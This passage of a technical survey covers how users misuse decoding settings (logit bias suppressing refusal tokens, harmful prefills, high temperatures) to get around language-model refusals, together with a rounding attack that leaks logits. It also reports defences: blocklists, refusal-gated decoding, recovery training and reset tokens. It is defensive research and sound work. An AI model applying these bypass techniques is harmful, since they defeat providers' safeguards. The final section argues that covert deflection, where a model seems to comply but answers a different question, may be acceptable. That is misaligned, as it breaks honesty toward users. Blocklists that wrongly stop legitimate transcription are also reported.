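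The evaluation of Dynaseal is thin. It compares the system's features with those of three existing services and its traffic with that of the two usual arrangements, but it doesn't include any attacks on the system. Dynaseal also needs the provider's cooperation, because the provider enforces the limits. It protects a company only against its own customers. A company that wanted to misuse the model itself could set whatever limits it liked, because it holds the signing secret, so the provider still needs its own rules.

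### What users can still change

All three companies still offer structured output, and Google and Anthropic both recommend it as a replacement for prefill. However, Anthropic has ended a related option called forced tool choice, which made the model call a tool (an outside function, such as a database search). Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* says that this model returns an error for such requests, and Fable 5.2 does the same. Developers can still require any tool call to fit an exact format, but the model decides whether to make one, so it can instead answer in ordinary text, including with a refusal.

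Anthropic's ban on prefill covers only the reply the model is about to write. Developers may still supply text for the assistant's earlier turns in a conversation.

Users can also send the same prompt repeatedly. Only limits on the number of requests, or monitoring that detects the repetition, address this.

One company's restrictions don't bind the others that host open-weight models. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks AI, for example, documents logit bias in its interface, as do the makers of serving programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio. Removing settings therefore works best for models whose weights stay private.

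### What legitimate users lose

Most ordinary uses of prefill have a substitute. Anthropic suggests structured output for developers who need data in a fixed format, and direct instructions for those who want to skip an introduction. Developers who used to insert reminders into the model's replies during long conversations can put them in the user's messages instead. Except for structured output, these substitutes are requests the model may occasionally fail to follow, so Anthropic also advises developers to remove any introduction that still appears.

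Logit bias is harder to replace for developers who want to adapt a model they can't retrain. Cohen and colleagues tested how well it works for this. They had a model answer practice questions, then used its successes and the probabilities of its tokens to calculate a bias for every token in the vocabulary. They added these same biases at every step of every later answer.

Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on 5,000 problems from the mathematics test MATH rose from 30.3% to 33.1%. Its accuracy on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, rose from 22.2% to 28.9%, but with only 45 questions and a margin of error of about 13 points, that gain could easily be chance. A second bias, designed to shorten answers, cut the average length of Llama's answers from 941 tokens to 864. Fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights, cut it to 466. The bias had almost no effect on the length of Qwen3-4B's answers.

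Cohen and colleagues attribute the modest results to the method's simplicity. One fixed bias can lead the model to finish sooner or format its answer properly, but it can't supply a missing step in a calculation. They recommend the method only where fine-tuning isn't possible.

For now, developers lose little in this respect when they lose logit bias. Cohen and colleagues tested their method on downloadable models run through vLLM, which developers can fine-tune anyway. Even in 2024, OpenAI's interface accepted a bias on at most 300 tokens, too few for the full method. About 1.3% of the 128,000 biases that they calculated for accuracy were large compared with the rest, and even those covered roughly 1,700 tokens.

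The method would, however, still work under the mildest of the 2024 fixes, which blocks the use of logprobs and logit bias in the same request. It collects probabilities from the unaltered model and applies the bias afterwards, so it never needs both at once. A provider that worries about leaks but wants to keep this use could choose that rule instead of removing the settings completely, if it accepts that the rule only makes extraction more expensive.

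### A leak through rounding

Interfaces that keep logit bias have another weakness, even if they return no logprobs. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, October 2026) reported that they expose the absolute size of the logits, which even complete logprobs conceal. Softmax gives the same probabilities if every logit rises by the same amount, so an outsider who sees only logprobs can't distinguish logits of 4 and 1 for tokens A and B from logits of 14 and 11. The outsider can learn that the difference is 3, but not how large the logits are. In exact arithmetic, adding a bias wouldn't reveal their size either.

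Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so large numbers are less precise than small ones. If a computer kept only three digits, adding 0.04 to 4.00 would give 4.04, but adding 0.04 to 14.0 would give 14.0 after rounding. The same bias can therefore change which of two tokens is chosen when the logits are small but not when they are large, so the token that appears reveals information about the size of the original logits. Under certain assumptions about the service, Chen and Gong could recover two logits exactly from at most 52 one-token answers.

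Researchers tested a version of the method on Qwen3-0.6B, a small public model, in vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, three programs for running language models. It succeeded on all 128 prompts in each program. They also extracted the final matrix of TinyStories-260K, up to a mathematical transformation. That took between 1.4 and 2.7 million one-token answers, even though the model is tiny, with a vocabulary of only 512 tokens. Nearly all of those answers were needed to find the differences between logits, which earlier attacks could already do, and the rounding leak supplied the remaining information.

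Chen and Gong didn't attack a commercial service. Their method assumes greedy decoding and logits that stay the same when a user repeats a prompt. In one of their tests, the logits shifted slightly when the computer processed a different number of requests at once. The method still worked when that number was fixed, but for 15 of 16 prompts it gave different values at two different numbers. A busy commercial service would be a harder target because the number of requests it processes at once changes constantly.

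The proposed fix is to subtract the largest logit from all the others before adding the user's bias:

$$z_i' = \left(z_i - \max_j z_j\right) + b_i$$

In the example, 4 and 1 become 0 and −3, and so do 14 and 11, so no later step can reveal which pair the model produced. Many programs already subtract the largest value later, to keep the numbers in softmax from growing too large, but that is too late to undo the effects of rounding.

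Chen and Gong checked this by shifting whole sets of logits by different amounts and applying biases chosen to expose the leak. Without the fix, the winning token differed in 2,578 of 38,968 comparisons between shifted copies. Subtracting the largest logit before applying the bias reduced that number to zero, while subtracting it afterwards left all 2,578 differences.

The fix has little effect on ordinary users. Across 9,216 random biases, it never changed which token greedy decoding chose. Chen and Gong also tested 3,168 biases set very close to the tipping point, and the fix changed the choice for 369 of them, always between tokens that rounding had previously left tied. Providers would also have to take care with repetition penalties, which can depend on the actual size of the logits and may behave differently if applied after the subtraction.

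Chen and Gong were preparing to notify the maintainers of the three programs when they published. Their fix stops only the leak caused by rounding. Logit bias would still reveal the differences between logits, as it did in 2024, so a provider that wants to hide those too has to remove the setting or replace it with a more limited one.

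## Can a token blacklist stop misuse?

A token blacklist can reliably keep particular strings out of a model's answers, whatever temperature or logit bias the user sets. This stops misuse only when the harm depends on those strings, which is uncommon. Nobody seems to have published a test of a dynamic blacklist against misuse of decoding parameters. The available evidence comes from a word game, a tool that removes clichés, and filters for documents and training data.

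### Three designs that share a name

A provider can block certain tokens during generation or search the text afterwards for forbidden strings. A narrower design only stops users from biasing certain protected tokens, such as those that usually begin a refusal.

Each list can be fixed, vary with the request, or change over time. For example, a quiz app can bar the answer to the player's current question, and a provider's staff can add terms they have seen in misuse. A list of protected refusal tokens would need an update with each new model, because models word their refusals differently.

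A blacklist tailored to each request usually adds little protection against misuse. To choose which words to bar, the provider first has to work out what harmful thing the user wants, and if it can do that, it can usually refuse the request. A blacklist that grows over time covers only wording that somebody has already used.

Companies that build on someone else's hosted model can't easily change a token ban while the model is generating an answer. *Sketch-Guided Constrained Decoding for Boosting Blackbox Large Language Models without Logit Access* (2024) points out that a logit bias stays the same throughout a request. Changing it at every token would require a new request each time, which is prohibitively expensive. The provider, however, can recalculate the ban before each token.

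Cruz (2026), in *ATLAS-RTC*, built a controller that monitors the text as the model writes and estimates how likely the answer is to break a required format. Its responses range from slightly biasing token choices to banning tokens and rewriting the last few. With Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the share of valid JSON answers from 56.7% to 76.7%. Cruz tested only the format of answers, though, and the controller doesn't yet detect changes in meaning.

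### How the software bars a token

Structured output already relies on the necessary machinery, which *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) sets out in pseudocode. For a blacklist, the steps are:

1. The model produces its logits.
2. The software adds the user's bias.
3. It sets the score of every barred token to minus infinity.
4. It divides the scores by the temperature, truncates, and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
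5. It draws a token, and the process repeats.

Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, a barred token has a probability of exactly zero. If $S$ is the set of barred tokens and the temperature is 1, each other token's probability before truncation becomes

$$P'(i) = \frac{P(i)}{1 - \sum_{j \in S} P(j)}$$

Banning a token raises the probabilities of the remaining tokens in proportion. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, banning the first leaves the others with 0.75 and 0.25. The ban doesn't favour a refusal over other continuations, and the most likely remaining token is often a synonym of the banned one.

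A finite penalty is weaker than minus infinity because users can cancel it. OpenRouter accepts biases from −100 to 100, so a user could undo a provider's penalty of 100. In the two-token example from the first chapter, where A has a logit of 4 and B a logit of 1, a penalised A would return to its original probability of 0.953. A penalty of 150 would leave A at −46 after the user added 100, but the user could also subtract 100 from B, taking it to −99 and making A the more likely token again. Suppressing the alternatives is harder with a real vocabulary, because there are far more of them than a user can bias. High temperatures also weaken small penalties, since they shrink every gap between scores. A score of minus infinity stays the same after adding 100 or dividing by any temperature.

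If a ban sets a token's logit to exactly minus infinity, it works the same before or after the user's bias. Applying it afterwards is safer, because some software might store a ban as a large negative number that a bias could offset. The ban has to come before truncation, because in the same example a top-p of 0.95 keeps only A, and banning A after that would leave no token to choose.

### One word, many splits

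A blacklist usually contains words, and a word can correspond to several sequences of tokens. Depending on the vocabulary, a model could write "cat" in four ways:

- cat
- c + at
- ca + t
- c + a + t

A word of $n$ letters can be split into tokens in up to $2^{n-1}$ ways, because each of the $n-1$ gaps between letters may or may not be a token boundary. For a nine-letter word such as "catatonic", that is up to 256 splits. The real number is smaller because the vocabulary doesn't contain every possible piece.

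Banning single tokens is a poor way to block a word. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes "catatonic" as "cat" followed by "atonic". Banning the first token also blocks every other word that begins with it. Even when the whole word is a single token, as "cat" is, the model can still spell it with "c" and "at".

The software can solve this by tracking letters instead of tokens. It uses an automaton, a simple program that records its current state and updates it with each new character. To bar the letters "cat", the automaton only has to record how many of them the text has just matched. Before the model generates each token, the software runs the letters of every candidate through the automaton and bars any token that would complete the match.

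| Text so far | Letters matched | Tokens barred next |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | "cat" |
| "c" | 1 | "at", "cat" |
| "ca" | 2 | "t", "cat" |

All four splits end at the same barred state, so one rule covers them. Several existing systems work this way, although they are designed to make a model produce certain strings. *LatticeBridge* (2026) tracks required phrases by their characters, so the result doesn't depend on how the model splits them. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) restricts answers to a list of permitted values and accepts every split of each one.

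*Trie Automata* describes the probability of unusual splits into tokens as negligible for strings a model has often seen in training. That is reassuring for ordinary use, but a user who can change scores or raise the temperature can make an unusual split more likely. A provider could force the model to use only the standard split of each word, but *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (2024) describes how forbidding some splits can change which answer the model ranks best.

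Blocking a sequence of letters is also too blunt, since "cat" appears inside "education" and "located". To block only the whole word, the software has to check what comes next. If it lets the model write "cat" and then blocks spaces and punctuation, the model has to continue with something like "catalogue", whether or not that makes sense.

Backtracking avoids this problem. The model generates text until it completes a forbidden word or phrase. The software then returns to the first token of that phrase, makes that token unlikely or impossible at that position, and resumes generation from there. The provider has to hold back the latest words until they have been checked, or users would see text that later disappears.

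Paech and colleagues compared backtracking with token bans on up to 8,000 overused words and phrases, such as "voice barely above a whisper". They used Gemma-3-12B to write 1,000 pieces of fiction under each condition, and another model graded the writing out of 100. Token bans with the longest list reduced the average grade from 67.8 to 28, and the text became repetitive, misspelled and incoherent. Backtracking removed all the listed phrases without lowering the grade, but it cut generation speed by 69% with 1,000 phrases and 96% with 8,000.

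A list of dangerous terms should require less backtracking than the cliché list, because ordinary customers would seldom trigger it. The cliché list contained phrases the model used constantly, so the software had to backtrack up to hundreds of times in one answer. A company building on a hosted model could run the backtracking itself, but the version made for hosted models' APIs needs logprobs, which OpenAI has withdrawn from some of its newest models.

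Paech and colleagues also offer a softer ban that allows a phrase when the model has no good alternative, so someone who asks for an essay on tapestry can still get the word "tapestry". In their tests, one setting removed 90% of the listed phrases from ordinary writing but allowed all of them when the prompt asked for them. This makes sense for clichés, but as a defence against misuse it would allow forbidden material whenever a user asked for it.

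### What a perfect word ban misses

In the game Taboo, a player describes a target word without using any of the forbidden words on a card. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) had two models play the game in Italian with 194 cards. Each card has its own forbidden words, so the study tested a blacklist that depends on the request.

When Gemma-3-4B wasn't told which words were forbidden, it used one of them, or a related form, in 64% of its descriptions. Telling it the words reduced this to about 7%, and either backtracking or a fixed ban on tokens reduced it to zero.

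Human annotators could still guess the target from 38% of the descriptions written under a ban, compared with 23% when the researchers had only told the models which words to avoid. Candussio and colleagues suggest that bans push models towards precise paraphrases, while instructions lead to vague and cautious descriptions. About 6% of the descriptions written under a ban switched into another language, usually English, French or Spanish.

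The other model, GPT-OSS-20B, showed a different weakness when it ran without reasoning. The list of forbidden words didn't include the target word itself, and banning the listed words made the model more likely to use it. The target word appeared in 3.1% of descriptions when the model had only instructions, and in 17.5% under either ban.

The study used small models in a game where the goal is to convey a meaning. People who misuse a model also want the meaning, and most won't care which words it uses. But following technical instructions requires much more information than guessing a word from a hint. Such instructions might become less useful without their exact terms, though the study didn't test this.

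Models can also get around a ban by using small spelling changes or closely related words, as earlier machine translation research cited by Paech and colleagues found. Adding these variants to the list also blocks more harmless text. The fixed ban in the Taboo study blocked any token that shared a beginning with a forbidden word, an average of 469 tokens per card. One card's forbidden words included the Italian phrase "per la miseria". Because "per" ("for") and "la" ("the") are ordinary words, the ban covered 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions and unrelated words.

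Some harmful text contains no unusual words. A scam email written to steal a password uses the same vocabulary as a genuine message from a bank, so no word list could block one without blocking the other. To block only the scam, the provider would need a filter based on meaning, and such filters also have limits, some of them provable.

### Protecting the words of a refusal

Rejecting logit biases on protected tokens is a much smaller task than listing harmful words, because the provider only has to stop users from making refusals less likely. The older Llama model that Qi and colleagues studied nearly always refused with one of two phrases, so a short list would have been enough. Newer models may need a longer list, because high temperatures lead them to refuse in less familiar words.

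Protecting refusal tokens from negative biases isn't enough, because raising the scores of other tokens has much the same effect as lowering theirs. The provider would also have to limit positive biases, which would come close to removing the bias setting altogether.

Carlini and colleagues proposed replacing logit bias with a list of tokens that the user bans. They designed it to prevent leaks, but it could also help against misuse. Users could no longer raise a token's score, but they could still ban the tokens that a refusal needs. If the provider exempted those tokens from the list, users could do neither. Developers could still block a competitor's name or an unwanted word, but not a few very common words, such as "I".

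A provider could limit even that loss by protecting the tokens only when the model seems likely to refuse a request. Howard and colleagues found that a model's activations predict its refusals almost perfectly, which suggests that this is feasible. This defence would not prevent misuse of high temperatures, though. OpenRouter's description of logit bias mentions no protected tokens.

### Word lists that cloud companies sell

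Searching the text instead of the tokens avoids the problem that a word can be split into tokens in different ways, since "cat" is the same string however it is split. Amazon, Microsoft and Google use this approach in their cloud services.

Amazon's filter covers both prompts and answers. According to AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, customers can list up to 10,000 items of up to three words each, and the filter looks for exact matches. They can also turn on a list of profanities that Amazon continually updates. Microsoft's *Use a blocklist in Azure OpenAI* describes entries of up to 1,000 characters, which can be exact strings or regular expressions. A regular expression is a pattern that can match many strings, such as several spellings of one word.

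These filters help a company control what its own customers see. They do less against parameter misuse, because the person who can change the decoding parameters is often the developer who chooses the word list, and a developer who wanted forbidden text would leave the list empty.

Google has a list of forbidden terms that customers don't control. Google Cloud's *Class FinishReason (1.153.1)* includes a code for answers that stopped because they contained such terms. When a filter blocks an answer, the service deletes the text and gives the model no feedback, according to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, so the model can't reword the answer.

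Users on Google's developer forum have reported that blacklists interrupt legitimate work. In *finishReason `BLOCKLIST`*, a user said Gemini 1.5 Pro stopped while transcribing legal documents on sensitive subjects, even with every adjustable safety setting off. The user asked whether the model could mask the forbidden terms and continue, and whether Google published the list. In *Wrongfully blocked and flagged text as PROHIBITED_CONTENT and BLOCKLIST*, another user described the same problem when translating a dataset into Filipino. Transcribers and translators are especially likely to trigger such filters because they have to reproduce someone else's words. Publishing the list would help them, but it would also show people trying to misuse the model which words to avoid.

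### The names ChatGPT wouldn't print

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT couldn't say "David Mayer". According to the AI Incident Database, the chatbot would stop partway through an answer, erase what it had written and show an error message. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that the same thing happened with the names of two American law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley.

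The failure depended on the exact string. ZME Science reported that ChatGPT readily discussed "David de Rothschild" and crashed only when it began to write "David Mayer". Some users suspected a connection with David Mayer de Rothschild, who said he had never asked for his name to be removed. Several people are called David Mayer, including a historian, and the filter blocked the name for all of them.

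OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold information about some people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it fixed the problem within days. Deccan Herald reported that the other names still stopped the chatbot after the fix. OpenAI wouldn't comment on individual cases.

It isn't clear how OpenAI chose the names. One was that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT had falsely described him as guilty in a bribery case, when he had actually alerted the authorities. That suggests OpenAI used the list to prevent defamation. But Mark Walters, who had sued the company for defamation, wasn't on it, according to a test described in another AI Incident Database report.

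Blocking Hood's name may have been meant to prevent false statements about him, but it also prevented all true ones and stopped ChatGPT from discussing anyone else with the same name. A list of dangerous terms would affect more people in the same way, since chemists, nurses and journalists need many of the words that a wrongdoer would use.

### Word lists compared with classifiers

Few published studies measure how well word lists work on model outputs. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) tested a pattern list on 29 drafts, 16 of which broke the rules. The list caught 11 of those 16 (a recall of 0.688). It also wrongly flagged four drafts, so 11 of its 15 flags were correct (a precision of 0.733). Ten of the violations were clear, and the test's designers wrote the other six to evade the list. If the list caught all ten clear violations, it caught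 only one of the other six. The sample is tiny and deliberately hard, so the results are weak evidence of error rates on ordinary traffic.

Larger tests come from developers who filter their models' training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) searched for documents related to biological threats by flagging any that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 scientific terms. This method found 98% of the relevant documents, but only 58% of the documents it flagged in a set of labelled papers were relevant, and that share fell to 44% after the researchers added general web pages. The second figure is lower partly because the researchers had picked those pages from ones the list had already flagged.

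The same study also tested the list with a classifier that reviewed the flagged documents and returned those it judged harmless. In the last phase of training, this combination removed 4.96% of documents, compared with 9.36% for the list alone. The resulting models scored almost the same on two tests of threat-related knowledge, averaging 30.4% with the classifier and 29.9% without it, compared with 39.7% for a model trained on unfiltered data. The average score on general knowledge was slightly higher with the classifier, at 57.9% instead of 55.5%. The list alone therefore removed many documents for no clear gain in safety.

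A blacklist may add nothing if a classifier already checks everything. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier at Anthropic to find documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also flagged documents containing many terms from a list, such as the names of dangerous substances, but adding this check to the classifier brought no consistent improvement. Chen and colleagues suggest the classifier was already catching most of the same documents.

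A list can still save money. In *Deep Ignorance*, simple string searches cleared more than 90% of documents, so the classifier only had to check the rest. A hosted provider could screen answers the same way, but anything the list missed would never reach the classifier. This matters more for answers than for training documents, because users can deliberately steer a model away from listed words, while most people who wrote the training documents weren't trying to evade a filter.

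Classifiers may also depend on vocabulary more than one would expect from their scores. *False Sense of Security* (2025) compared probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, with a simple method that only counts words and pairs of words. On common sets of harmful and harmless prompts, word counting was usually more than 95% accurate, close to the probes. Such test sets can't show whether a classifier detects harmful meaning or only recognises certain words, as a blacklist does.

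## Can a model keep its refusals under any setting?

No published method makes refusals hold under every decoding setting, but several make them much harder to remove. A provider can check what the model would answer under greedy decoding before sampling. In tests on seven small models, this check restored about four-fifths of the refusals that a temperature of 2.0 would have removed. Providers can also train a model to recover after a harmful opening, or to give a harmless answer when the user's settings prevent it from refusing. Researchers have tested few of these methods against attackers who knew about them.

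### Checking the greedy answer first

The obvious way to keep a model's greedy refusals at high temperatures is to generate a complete greedy answer first, return it if it is a refusal, and otherwise discard it and sample as the user asked. That nearly doubles the time per answer. Howard and colleagues get almost the same result with refusal-gated decoding, which usually needs only the first few tokens:

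1. The software reads the prompt and generates up to three tokens greedily, whatever temperature the user chose.
2. After each token, it compares the text so far with a list of known refusal openings. The text matches if it could still grow into one of them, as "I" could grow into "I cannot", or if it already begins with one.
3. If the text stops matching, the software discards it and samples an answer from the original prompt with the user's settings.
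4. If the text still matches after three tokens, greedy decoding continues. The user receives the greedy answer if it matches to the end. Otherwise the software goes back to step 3.

The software stores its computations on the prompt so it doesn't have to repeat them. The list combines a public set of refusal phrases, a few handwritten ones, and between 2 and 20 openings learned from each model's refusals. Howard and colleagues kept a learned opening only if at least 98% of the training answers that began with it were refusals.

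Prompts that pass the gate get exactly the answers they would have had without it. For a prompt $p$, the output is

$$Y(p) = \begin{cases} g(p) & \text{if } R(p) = 1 \\ S_T(p) & \text{if } R(p) = 0 \end{cases}$$

where $g(p)$ is the greedy answer, $S_T(p)$ is an ordinary sample at temperature $T$, and $R(p)$ is 1 if the greedy answer matches the list. Greedy decoding involves no random choice, so $R(p)$ depends only on the prompt, and the sample starts again from the bare prompt. If the model would have named a new tea "Amber Mist" in 3% of its answers at the user's temperature, it still does. If the software kept the greedy tokens and continued from them, every answer to that prompt would begin with the same words.

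At temperature 2.0, the gate raised the average share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%. The largest gain was for Qwen3.8-27B on WildJailbreak, from 84.0% to 96.1%. The gate is particularly useful against people who ask repeatedly, because it returns the same refusal every time. For Gemma-4-E4B, the share of refused prompts that produced at least one coherent non-refusal in ten tries fell from 38.2% to 5.9%. The result was weakest for Qwen2.5-7B, where the share fell from 25.1% to 11.9%.

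For prompts that the model doesn't refuse, the gate added 2.2% to 4.3% to the median time per answer, depending on the model. Howard and colleagues limited answers to 128 tokens. The probe uses the same few tokens however long the answer is, so the relative delay should be smaller for longer answers.

A variant of the method skips the probe in clear cases by using the classifier described earlier, which predicts from the model's activations whether the greedy answer would be a refusal. If the estimated probability of a refusal is high enough, the software returns the greedy answer. If it is low enough, the software samples immediately. Otherwise, it runs the ordinary gate. This variant cut the added time to at most 0.5% and preserved about as many refusals. For six of the seven models, the timings exclude computing the activations, which the researchers had done in advance. For Llama-3.1-8B,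 they included this step, and the added time was still only about 0.2%.

### What the gate can't fix

The gate can't make a model refuse a prompt that it would answer under greedy decoding. Llama-3.1-8B refused 73.7% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts under greedy decoding, and 75.7% at temperature 2.0 with the gate. The gate also preserves mistaken refusals. At temperature 2.0, Gemma-4-E4B answered 76.6% of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts with ordinary sampling but 68.5% with the gate.

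Some refusals pass through the gate because their wording isn't on the list. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gate missed 20.3% of the greedy refusals. The model usually refused again when it sampled an answer, so only 4.3% of its refusals were lost. Across all seven models, the gate missed 715 greedy refusals in at least one run. Only 181 opened with an explicit refusal, while 263 began by changing the subject and 188 by objecting to the request. A longer list would catch more explicit refusals, but harmless answers can also begin by changing the subject.

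On Llama-3.1-8B, Howard and colleagues tried a looser gate, which kept probing if a refusal was among the likelier continuations. On WildJailbreak at temperature 2.0, it raised the share of preserved refusals from 98.5% to 99.3%. On JailbreakBench, the ordinary gate already preserved every refusal, and the looser one only made the model refuse more harmless requests. The share of prompts that the model handled as the test set prescribes fell from 89.4% to 84.0%.

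The tests varied only the temperature. The gate should also resist logit bias if the software runs the probe on the model's original scores and applies the user's bias afterwards. It would do little against a prefill, because the model then doesn't write its own opening.

### Training a model to recover from a bad start

The gate leaves the model itself as easy to divert as before. Qi and colleagues changed the model instead, by training it on answers that begin badly and then turn into refusals. They explain the idea by splitting the probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ into two factors:

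$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Here $h_1$ is the answer's first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Ordinary safety training mostly reduces the first factor. Suppose it cuts the first factor to 0.001 but leaves the second at 0.9. If a user's settings then raise the first factor to 0.1, the probability of the whole answer rises from 0.0009 to 0.09. If training had also cut the second factor to 0.01, the same settings would raise that probability to only 0.001.

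To reduce the second factor, Qi and colleagues put together 256 examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training steps that used these examples, the model learned to refuse straight away. In the other half, they cut the harmful answer off after 1 to 100 tokens and trained the model to continue with the refusal. The resulting text is abrupt, with a refusal in the middle of an instruction. They mixed in harmless instructions, paired with the model's own earlier answers, to keep it useful. The training minimised

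$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\right] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability for a text, $r$ is the refusal, $h_{\le k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, and $x'$ and $y'$ are a harmless instruction and its answer. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, harmless examples carried most of the weight.

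They applied this to Llama-2-7B-Chat and measured how often attacks produced harmful answers before and after.

| Attack and test set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Varied temperature, top-k and top-p, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied temperature, top-k and top-p, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| Harmful prefill of 5 tokens, HEx-PHI | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful prefill of 40 tokens, HEx-PHI | 57.0% | 4.5% |
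| Automatically optimised prompt (GCG), HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The model lost little usefulness. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The protection was weakest against optimised prompts, which change the model's input as well as the start of its answer.

This is the most direct evidence that training can protect refusals against changed settings, but it comes from one small model released in 2023. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested the training with much longer harmful openings and found that its effect fades. With an opening of 500 tokens, a version of Gemma-2-9B trained this way refused between 47% and 61% of requests, depending on the test set, compared with at most 1.3% for the original model. Long openings matter mainly for models that still let users write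 the start of the response (a prefill), including any with downloadable weights.

Further training can erase the protection. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues gave the trained Gemma model 50 steps of training on harmless instructions, and its refusal rate after a 100-token harmful opening fell from 90% to 10%. A provider that lets customers fine-tune its models would have to repeat the safety training or test each new version. In the same study, the method also made Llama 2 refuse more harmless requests, although it had almost no such effect on Gemma.

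Their own proposal does not change the model's weights. At regular intervals, the software copies the unfinished answer, inserts the markers that normally open the model's turn, and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software stops the answer. This check restored refusals in 79% to 94% of cases for Gemma-2-9B after 500-token harmful openings. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, refused less than 25% of requests after a 100-token opening without the check, and more than 95% with it, even after a 500-token opening. The user may still see some harmful text before the software stops the answer.

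### Letting the model start again

A model can also be trained to discard a bad start. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B to produce a special reset token when an answer becomes unsafe. The software then deletes the answer up to that token, and the user sees only the new one. Here the model itself produces the signal to go back, whereas the cliché-removing software described in the previous chapter goes back when it finds a listed phrase.

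The researchers gave 1,033 harmful prompts to these models and to versions trained on the same data without resets. The table shows the share of prompts that got an unsafe answer.

| Model and decoding | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, greedy | 10.8% | 6.1% |
| Gemma, one sample at temperature 1 | 25.2% | 7.6% |
| Gemma, worst of ten samples | more than 80% | 39% |
| Llama, greedy | 5.2% | 1.5% |
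| Llama, one sample at temperature 1 | 14.4% | 2.8% |
| Llama, worst of ten samples | 66% | 16% |

Random sampling more than doubled the ordinary models' unsafe answers, but added less than two percentage points to the unsafe-answer rate of the models that could reset. Zhang, Chi and colleagues acknowledge that the ten-sample results are still poor. The ordinary models were also unusually weak, because the researchers trained them from base versions with only 1,367 safety examples. Resetting might help less in a commercial model that already refuses reliably.

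Resets have little effect on normal use, since the models almost never reset on harmless requests. On the harmful prompts, users waited about a second longer for the first visible token.

The method depends on a reset token that a user might suppress. Applying a logit bias of −20 to this token made the Llama model twice as unsafe, so the researchers assume that the provider blocks users from biasing it. Protecting one special token is much easier than protecting all the words of a refusal, but the provider would still have to limit positive biases on other tokens.

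### Answering a neighbouring question

Suppressing refusal words also works against a model that has learned to refuse late, because a user who can lower the scores of those words at the start of an answer can lower them at every later step. In *Strategic Deflection*, Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues (2025) trained models to deflect harmful requests without using refusal words. If someone asks for ideas for stealing from a museum and the settings prevent a refusal, the model describes how museums protect their collections.

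The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each of the 100 harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct as a harmless question on the same subject. They then collected 34 phrases that models typically use to begin a helpful answer. For each pair of request and phrase, Mistral-7B wrote two answers that began with the phrase, one to the harmless question and one to the harmful request. This gave 3,400 examples, of which they used 2,890 for training. Each example consists of a harmful prompt $p$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$.

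The training method, contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), minimises a loss with two parts:

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid p) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid p)\big)\right] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid p)\right]$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are constants. The first part of the loss falls as the model favours the harmless answer more over the harmful one. Both answers begin with the same phrase, so its probability cancels out of the difference and this part acts only on what follows. The second part keeps the probability of the harmless answer high in absolute terms.

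Rachidy and colleagues tested three models on 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Their attack forced a compliant opening and suppressed words typical of refusals throughout the answer. The table shows how often the attack produced harmful text.

| Model | Original | Qi and colleagues' training | Strategic Deflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 92.6% | 59.4% | 34.9% |
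| Llama-3.2-3B | 89.3% | not tested | 8.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.7% | not tested | 13.1% |

The Llama 2 comparison somewhat favours the new method, because that method's training examples all began with compliant phrases, as the attack's answers did. It still supports the researchers' main point that refusals coming late in an answer are vulnerable when a user can suppress refusal words throughout.

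The training method also mattered. A version of Llama-3.2-3B trained with a more common technique, direct preference optimisation, still gave harmful answers to 72.6% of the prompts. Both techniques used the same configuration, so some of that gap may come from settings that suited CPO better.

Ordinary abilities hardly changed. On shortened, 100-question versions of standard tests, general-knowledge scores fell by one or two points and truthfulness scores rose by two to six, differences that could easily be due to chance.

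### Is it acceptable to deflect without saying so?

Strategic Deflection makes the model appear to comply without giving the user what they asked for. The deception is intentional, but Rachidy and colleagues do not address it in their discussion of ethics, which covers the risk that publishing attacks helps attackers. Arguably, someone who disables a model's refusals to plan a theft has no claim to a candid answer. They would also know to try again if the model openly refused.

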